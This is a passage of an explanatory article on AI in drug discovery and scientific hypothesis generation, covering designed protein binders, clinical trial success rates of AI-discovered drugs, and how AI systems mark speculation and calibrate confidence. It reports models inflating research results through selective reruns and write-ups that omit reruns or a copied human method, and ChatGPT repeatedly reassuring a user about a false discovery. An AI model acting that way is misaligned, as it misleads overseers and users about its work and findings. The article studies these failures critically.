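The failures were concentrated in a few targets. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to hold on to, was confirmed to bind. Only three designs bound BBF-14, an artificial protein, and all three bound fairly weakly. Opus 4.8 designed binders for TNFα, an immune signal that the arthritis drug Humira blocks, but the generally stronger Mythos Preview did not, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

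A newer model, Mythos 5.1, reached a hit rate of nearly 50% on 12 targets, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. On three of them, its best designs bound ten times more tightly than the best competition entries. For one of the three, a protein from the Nipah virus, the comparison covers only entries aimed at the same part of the protein. An entry aimed at another part bound about as tightly as the model's best design.

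### Why a binder isn't a medicine

Researchers measure how tightly a binder holds its target by the dissociation constant, K_D. If there is much more binder than target, the share of target molecules with a binder attached is

share bound = C / (C + K_D)

where C is the concentration of the binder. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a binder with a K_D of 10 nanomolar occupies half of the target molecules, while one with a K_D of 1,000 nanomolar occupies 1%. Anthropic's models produced binders with a K_D below 10 nanomolar for at least six targets. Tight binding matters because it lets a drug work at a lower dose.

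A protein can bind TNFα tightly without blocking it, if it attaches to a part that TNFα doesn't use for signalling. A drug must also avoid attaching to other proteins, last long enough in the blood, reach the right tissue and not provoke a harmful immune reaction. Some of Opus 4.8's TNFα binders also attached to the monkey and mouse versions of the protein, which would make animal studies easier. Anthropic calls a tight binder "just the first step" towards a drug, and notes that such small designed proteins aren't a standard type of drug.

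### How often do AI-discovered drugs pass trials?

For years, the main evidence on this question came from Jayatunga and colleagues' *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), which examined the drug pipelines of companies founded around AI. By the end of 2023, 21 of the 24 molecules that had completed phase 1 had succeeded (88%), as had four of the ten with phase 2 results (40%). With so few drugs, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97% in phase 1 and from 12% to 74% in phase 2.

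The phase 1 rate was well above the historical average, estimated at roughly 40–65%, while the phase 2 rate was about normal. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* interprets this difference in terms of what each phase tests. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and the results gave no sign that AI had become better at predicting that.

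Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found much the same pattern when comparing AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at similar companies. In the most recent three-year period, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase 1, a substantially higher rate than the others, but their phase 2 success rate was about the same. Too few had reached the end of phase 3 to analyse. The comparison with similar companies improves on a historical average, though Roland warns that the group of AI-enabled programmes was fairly small.

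A high phase 1 success rate may also reflect the choice of targets. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI-derived programmes involve established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland likewise found that the largest share of programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target.

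The choice of targets could explain the whole difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drugs for familiar targets pass phase 1 80% of the time and drugs for new targets 40% of the time, regardless of who designs them. A group of companies with 90% familiar targets would have a 76% success rate, while a group with 30% familiar targets would have a 52% success rate. The first group would look better at designing drugs only because it chose easier targets.

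### Multiplying the phases

A drug has to pass every phase, so its chance of approval is the product of its chances at each step. *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* gives industry success rates of 52% for phase 1, 28.9% for phase 2, and 8.1% overall. These figures imply a rate of about 54% for phase 3 and regulatory approval combined. The table uses that same rate for AI-discovered drugs, because they have no track record at those stages yet.

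| Case | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 and approval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 52% | 28.9% | 54% | 8% |
| Rates from Jayatunga and colleagues | 88% | 40% | 54% | 19% |
| Roland's phase 1 rate, average phase 2 | 75% | 28.9% | 54% | 12% |
| Perfect phase 1, average phase 2 | 100% | 28.9% | 54% | 16% |
| Average phase 1, doubled phase 2 | 52% | 57.8% | 54% | 16% |

Going by the second row, AI appears to more than double a drug's chance of approval, but about half of that gain comes from a phase 2 rate based on ten drugs. The overall chance would be 6% if the true phase 2 rate were at the low end of its plausible range, and 35% if it were at the high end. Jayatunga and colleagues consider 40% normal for phase 2, whereas the industry average in the table is 28.9%, so the two sources probably count success differently.

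Even if every drug passed phase 1, the overall success rate would reach only 16% unless the later phases also improved. Doubling the phase 2 success rate would have about the same effect, and that rate could still rise further. Better choices of target would therefore help more in the long run than safer molecules.

### What counts as AI-discovered?

Success rates also depend on which drugs an analysis includes. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, Jayatunga and colleagues counted molecules and vaccines that AI had discovered, existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease, and drugs whose target AI had found. An existing drug has often passed safety tests already, so its success in phase 1 is weak evidence of AI's ability.

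People also do much of the work on any drug. *Computer-aided drug discovery* lists AI-assisted candidates now in trials, but cautions that all of them also relied on extensive chemistry, pharmacology and laboratory testing. It doesn't treat these candidates as evidence that AI improves success rates.

Whether Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib counts as AI-designed depends on the definition. In two phase 3 trials, more than half of the patients who took it had at least a 90% improvement on a standard scale, and about 30% had completely clear skin. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-Designed Pill Bests BMS' Sotyktu in Head-to-Head Psoriasis Trial* calls it AI-designed. But an approved drug, Sotyktu, already targeted the same protein, TYK2. Nimbus Therapeutics developed zasocitinib with the software company Schrödinger, whose methods rely heavily on physics simulations of molecules as well as machine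 learning.

Zasocitinib, which counts as AI-designed under a broad definition, has succeeded in phase 3. No drug has done so under a narrower definition that requires AI to have found the target too. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) reports that as of October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Zasocitinib could be the first under the broad definition. The FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

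### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, meets the strict definition. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs and usually gets steadily worse. Insilico used AI to pick the target, TNIK, a protein involved in scarring, and to generate the molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for formal preclinical work. The drug reduced scarring in animals and was safe and tolerable in a phase 1 trial of 78 healthy people.

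*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the 12-week phase 2a trial, in which 71 patients in China were randomly assigned to a placebo (17 patients) or to the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day (18 patients each). The trial mainly tested safety, and the share of patients with side effects was similar in all four groups. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

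The trial attracted attention for its results on forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after a full breath. This capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo.

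The groups differ by 118.7 mL. A rough calculation from their two intervals puts the range for that difference at about −10 to +250 mL, so the result is promising but doesn't quite rule out that the drug has no effect. The result also comes from one of three doses, and groups this small can differ by chance in how sick the patients are or which other medicines they take. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that quality-of-life results were inconclusive.

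Promising 12-week results in this disease don't always last. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that another drug, bexotegrast, also slowed the loss of lung capacity in a 12-week phase 2 trial. A bexotegrast trial planned for 1,113 patients began in July 2024 and ended nine months later, according to its listing on ctis.eu. Independent safety monitors had recommended stopping it.

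*Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) describes the drug's current phase 3 trial, which will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, treat them for 52 weeks and measure how fast their lung capacity declines. If half of them take a placebo, each group will be about nine times as large as in phase 2a. This should cut the uncertainty due to chance to about a third for a measurement that varies between patients by the same amount in both trials. Nerandomilast, which the FDA approved for the same disease in 2025, was tested in a phase 3 trial with 1,177 patients.

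### Candidates that developers dropped

IntuitionLabs lists several AI-linked drugs that developers have abandoned, including these four.

| Drug | Developer | Disease | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Dropped after phase 1 |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Eczema | Failed to show a benefit in phase 2 |
| REC-994 | Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Dropped after longer follow-up in phase 2 didn't confirm early signs of benefit |
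| SGR-2921 | Schrödinger | Acute myeloid leukaemia | Halted in phase 1 after two treatment-related deaths |

DSP-1181 was an early test of AI drug design, and *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that its safety results were good. The drug did not move on to phase 2, so whether it counts as a phase 1 success depends on whether an analysis defines success as safety or as progression to phase 2.

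The same definition of "AI-discovered" has to apply to failures and successes. Schrödinger's methods contributed to both zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, and SGR-2921, a leukaemia drug, so anyone who counts the first as a success for AI should probably count the second as a failure. REC-994 was an existing compound that Recursion matched to a new disease with the help of machine learning, so its failure is weak evidence about whether AI can design molecules, but it does count against the hypothesis that the compound would help these patients.

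## How should an AI system mark what is speculation?

It can take years of trials to find out that the hypothesis behind a drug was false. Until then, readers depend on how clearly a proposal separates what someone has measured from what its writer only suspects. Mitchener and colleagues had experts check 102 statements from three reports by Kosmos, Edison Scientific's research system. The team sorted the statements into results of Kosmos's own data analysis, facts from published papers, and interpretations that combined the two. For each statement, the experts did a fresh analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, and marked it as supported or refuted.

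| Kind of statement | Supported | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The counts are worked out from the published percentages. With only 19 interpretations, their true accuracy rate is very uncertain, but it is probably lower than the others. If interpretations were as reliable as the rest, eight or more errors among 19 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The experts could also give only two marks. Existing knowledge may neither confirm nor contradict a new interpretation, so some of the eight may have been untested ideas rather than mistakes.

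The overall figure of 79.4% averages over this difference, so it depends on the mix of statements. At these rates, a report would be about 82% accurate if one statement in ten were an interpretation, and about 71% accurate if half were. A developer could raise the figure by adding routine measurements. But a laboratory deciding what to do next relies mostly on the interpretations, which are the least reliable statements.

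### Why a citation doesn't support an inference

Kosmos attaches a source to every statement, either a paper or the notebook where it ran an analysis. This lets a reader check a measurement or a published fact. An interpretation goes beyond its sources, so it can be false even if they are all accurate.

For example, Kosmos went further than the human researchers in its study of cooled mouse brains. Cells can recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA or make them from scratch. Kosmos found that the finished building blocks had become more plentiful, but that their levels weren't strongly correlated with those of the ingredients for making new ones. It concluded that the cells were recycling more. The notebook supports the correlations but not this conclusion, because the data show how much of each molecule was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were making it. Mitchener and colleagues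 acknowledge that the conclusion isn't definitive.

A more useful note would list the statements an interpretation depends on and the assumption that connects them. Here the assumption is that a weak correlation rules out new production, and a biochemist could object to it at once if it were written down.

### Four kinds of label

The table applies four kinds of label to the earlier conjecture about sirolimus and liver fat.

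| Kind of label | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Type of statement | "Conjecture: sirolimus will reduce liver fat in patients with little STARD10." | How likely it is |
| Wording | "Sirolimus might reduce liver fat in these patients." | How likely "might" is |
| Numerical probability | "There is a 2% chance that sirolimus reduces liver fat in these patients." | Where the number comes from |
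| What would refute it | "This is wrong if liver fat falls by less than a fifth in six months." | How likely it is |

Labels that give the type of claim, such as established fact or speculation, are the easiest to check. If a system marks a line as established fact, a reader can ask for the source. But the model also writes the labels, so it can invent a mechanism and mark it as established fact. A separate program should therefore check every line with that label against the literature.

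Marking speculation with words suits ordinary conversation, but people read the same words very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

A numerical probability avoids the ambiguity of verbal hedges, and someone can score it once the result is in. But it can also suggest more knowledge than the system has, since a model can write "2%" as easily as it writes a false mechanism. The system can also state what would refute a claim, which doesn't require estimating a probability. This exposes vague claims, because nobody can say what would refute "sirolimus restores metabolic balance in susceptible patients".

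A research proposal can use several of these together: a type for every line, and a probability and a refuting result for the conjecture.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the hypotheses to which it gives a 20% chance turn out to be true. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is a common way to grade probabilities:

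Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of hypotheses, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the hypothesis was true and 0 if not. A lower score is better. Suppose two models each give probabilities for the same five hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Result | Model A | Squared error | Model B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 90% | 0.01 | 95% | 0.00 |
| 2 | False | 70% | 0.49 | 95% | 0.90 |
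| 3 | True | 40% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 4 | False | 20% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 5 | False | 10% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Average | | | 0.18 | | 0.47 |

Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so model B's confidence is worse than no information. Answering 40% every time would score 0.24 and be perfectly calibrated, since two of the five hypotheses were true, but it would not help a laboratory choose between them. Model A does better because it gave the true hypotheses higher probabilities on average.

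The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards a model for reporting its actual confidence. If a model's best estimate is 30%, stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating either 10% or 50% gives 0.25. A test that only counts right answers doesn't penalize misstated confidence, so it encourages confident guessing.

Brier scores can mislead when most hypotheses are unlikely. If only 2% of a pool is true, a model that gives every hypothesis a 0% chance scores 0.02, which looks excellent even though the model hasn't separated the true hypotheses from the false ones. Evaluators should therefore compare a model's score with the score it would get by giving every hypothesis the base rate. The Brier score also barely distinguishes a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, although that difference decided whether the hypothetical new treatment was worth testing. A logarithmic score is better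 for distinguishing such small probabilities because it heavily penalises a model for giving a very low probability to something that happens.

Five results are far too few to measure calibration. Even if a model gave 100 hypotheses a 10% chance of being true and all of them were tested, the share that turned out to be true could differ from 10% by six percentage points through luck.

### How well does stated confidence match the results?

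Models' confidence seems least reliable for new ideas. In an experiment by Jansen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was overconfident about its novel laws but underconfident, by seven to nine percentage points, about the laws it wrote for accuracy. The comparison is approximate because GPT-4.1 estimated whether each law held, while the researchers scored the law's predictions.

*SciPredict* found that models were right about 20% of the time whether or not they rated an outcome as predictable, while human experts were more accurate on the outcomes they rated as predictable. A laboratory therefore couldn't use the models' ratings to decide which predictions to trust.

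Newer models can be underconfident too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 apparently was in Yang and Shi's experiment, where it rated many of its mostly true claims as unlikely.

A laboratory can correct a consistent bias if it has records. If a model's "70%" hypotheses have come true 30% of the time, the laboratory can read the next "70%" as 30%. It would need separate corrections for cautious and novel hypotheses, since GPT-4.1 erred in opposite directions on the two. It would also need new records for each new model.

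### Qualifications that disappear in summaries

An accurate label doesn't help people who read only a summary that leaves it out. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked almost 5,000 summaries of scientific texts by ten language models for claims broader than the originals, as when "sirolimus lowered liver fat in these 12 mice" becomes "sirolimus lowers liver fat". The three worst models broadened claims in 26–73% of their summaries. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by people. Telling the models to be accurate didn't solve the problem. These models are now old, so the rates may have changed.

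A label marking a claim as speculation could also be lost within one research system. Kosmos's agents share their work through summaries, which later agents use to choose new tasks, in runs of up to 20 cycles. If a label had to pass through 20 summaries and each had a 95% chance of keeping it, it would have a 36% chance of reaching the final report. Developers can make this loss less likely by storing the label in a separate field that each agent has to copy, and by putting it in the same sentence as the claim rather than in a closing paragraph on limitations.

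### Reports that mislead without a false sentence

Some write-ups mislead by what they omit. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a new method for training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the models' methods with a recent human one that the models hadn't seen.

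Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to the human method. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. Adjusting for the slowdown and removing gains from repeated runs left 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

The write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had rerun nearly identical training several times, which gives a useless method more chances at a lucky score. The best of five runs is on average more than one standard deviation above the method's true average. The transcripts of both models contain reasoning that the reruns would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their mechanisms at length without making clear that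 these mechanisms had little effect or came from earlier work.

Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", and they leave open how far the behaviour was deliberate. Labelling each sentence would not have caught the problem, because a writer can correctly mark a score as "measured" and still leave out four lower scores from the same method. The report also has to state how many runs there were and how the writer chose among them, and someone has to check those statements against the logs.

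A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score by building on part of the human method, which was probably in its training data. It had searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation, but its write-up didn't mention the method either, so a reader would have mistaken a partial copy for a new idea.

### People persuaded that they had made a breakthrough

Chatbots have also convinced people without scientific training that they had made major discoveries. The New York Times reported in August 2025 on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who had spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He started with a question about π and came to believe he had found a new kind of mathematics that could break internet encryption. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. He began to doubt the theory after describing it to another chatbot,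 Google's Gemini, which told him it was very unlikely to be true.

Fifty reassurances in one conversation are far from 50 independent opinions, because each reply continues the same text, which by then contains hundreds of pages of agreement. The model may also have learned to please its users. Brooks was right to ask, but he asked a source with the same bias every time.

A new conversation, preferably with a different model, is a better check. The user can present the idea as a stranger's and ask for the closest earlier work and the most serious error, since asking "is this new?" encourages the model to say yes. If a computer can test the idea, as with a method for breaking encryption, running the test is better than asking any chatbot.

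### What developers and journals ask for

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave. One of its five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, which was the problem in Brooks's case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in substance to the old one but welcomes a new section that requires the model to make its actions easy for people to follow.

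The October 2025 version gave more specific advice on uncertainty. In it, OpenAI (2025) told models to express doubt whenever it would or should affect what the user does, to be more explicit when a mistake would have serious consequences, and to use ordinary phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages unless asked for them. OpenAI ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

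This advice is sensible for questions with known answers, such as the population of Paraguay. It fits hypotheses less well, because nobody yet knows which are right and a researcher comparing 30 drug candidates needs numbers. Scientists who use a chatbot under such a rule should ask for probabilities. The 2025 version also counted deliberately withholding important information as a lie of omission, so a write-up that knowingly concealed reruns would violate it.

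In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules. Neither approach has fully worked, judging by OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its Spec. Later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s when OpenAI measured compliance with the whole Spec, which covers much more than uncertainty.

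Journal rules on AI mostly cover who is responsible for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to disclose whether and how they used AI. It doesn't allow chatbots to be listed as authors, because they can't take responsibility for the work. *Nature* and its sister journals have similar rules. An author can follow all of these rules and still present a model's guess as an established mechanism. It would help if journals also asked authors which hypotheses and interpretations came from a model, and how they have since been tested.

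### Do people ignore constant hedging?

One objection to labels is that readers stop noticing them. If every sentence contains "may" or "could", readers can't use those words to tell weak claims from strong ones.

Hedges are more useful to a reader when they appear much more often on wrong claims than on right ones. About 21% of the Kosmos statements were wrong. Suppose a system hedged 95% of its wrong statements and 90% of its right ones. A hedged statement would then be wrong about 22% of the time, barely more often than statements overall. If the system instead hedged 60% of its wrong statements and 15% of its right ones, a hedged statement would be wrong about half the time, and a reader would have good reason to check it.

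Heavy hedging doesn't prevent overstatement in research papers by AI agents. R&D World describes the two rejected papers from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* as "dense and heavily hedged" and reports that the reviewers scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, partly for unsupported conclusions. One reviewer thought the results came from choices made after the fact.

Hedges can still work when readers notice them. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, though they still accepted some of its wrong ones. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The experiment was too short to show whether people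 would keep noticing such phrases after seeing them for months.

The objection is therefore a good argument against hedging everything, but not against labelling speculation. A system should state well-supported facts plainly and attach warnings only to the claims that need them. In the sirolimus proposal, those claims are the assumption that STARD10 restrains mTORC1 and the conjecture about patients.

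### A public register of AI hypotheses

Labels would be more informative if people could look up how often a model's earlier hypotheses had succeeded. A public register could provide that record by listing each hypothesis before anyone tests it and adding the result afterwards, including failures. An entry for the sirolimus proposal might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
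| Source | Model version, instructions and the papers it searched |
| Number of proposals from the same run | 400 |
| Established facts | Sirolimus inhibits mTORC1; STARD10 transfers lipids (with sources) |
| Assumption | STARD10 restrains mTORC1 (no source found) |
| Conjecture | Sirolimus will reduce liver fat in patients with little STARD10 |
| Probability | 2% |
| First test | Remove STARD10 from cells; stop if mTORC1 doesn't become more active |
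| Result | Not tested, supported, failed, inconclusive or abandoned |

The number of proposals matters because one success means much less if it came from 400 attempts than from four. "Inconclusive" needs its own category because a test can fail for practical reasons, as happened when the crystal samples stuck to their crucibles. With enough entries, anyone could calculate hit rates and Brier scores for each model and field. Dated entries would also help settle disputes over who had an idea first. Training on published failures might lead future models to propose the null hypotheses that current models neglect.

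Medicine has a precedent in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials, which opened in 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that 17 of 30 large, US government-funded heart-disease trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 published later. Registration probably contributed to the drop by making it harder to change a trial's main measure after seeing the results, but other practices changed over the same period.

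A register for AI hypotheses would face a problem that the trial register doesn't have, because proposals cost almost nothing to produce. A company could enter 100,000 guesses and advertise the few that came true. Scoring the probability it gave for every tested entry would discourage this. If 0.2% of the guesses were true, a company that gave each a 50% chance would get a Brier score of 0.25, while one that gave each a 0.2% chance would get 0.002 (lower is better). But laboratories would test only the entries that looked promising, so the register would also need to pay for tests of a random sample.

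Companies would hesitate to register a drug candidate publicly before applying for a patent. They could instead register a cryptographic hash of the hypothesis, a short code computed from the text that reveals nothing about it but changes if anyone alters a word. They would then have to publish the text by a fixed date whether or not the hypothesis succeeded, because otherwise they could reveal only their successes. Hypotheses about making pathogens more dangerous should never be made public.

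Deadlines for reporting results need enforcement. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41% of trials legally required to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year did so. Medical journals made registration routine in 2005 by refusing to publish unregistered trials, and they could similarly refuse papers on AI-proposed hypotheses from laboratories with overdue results.
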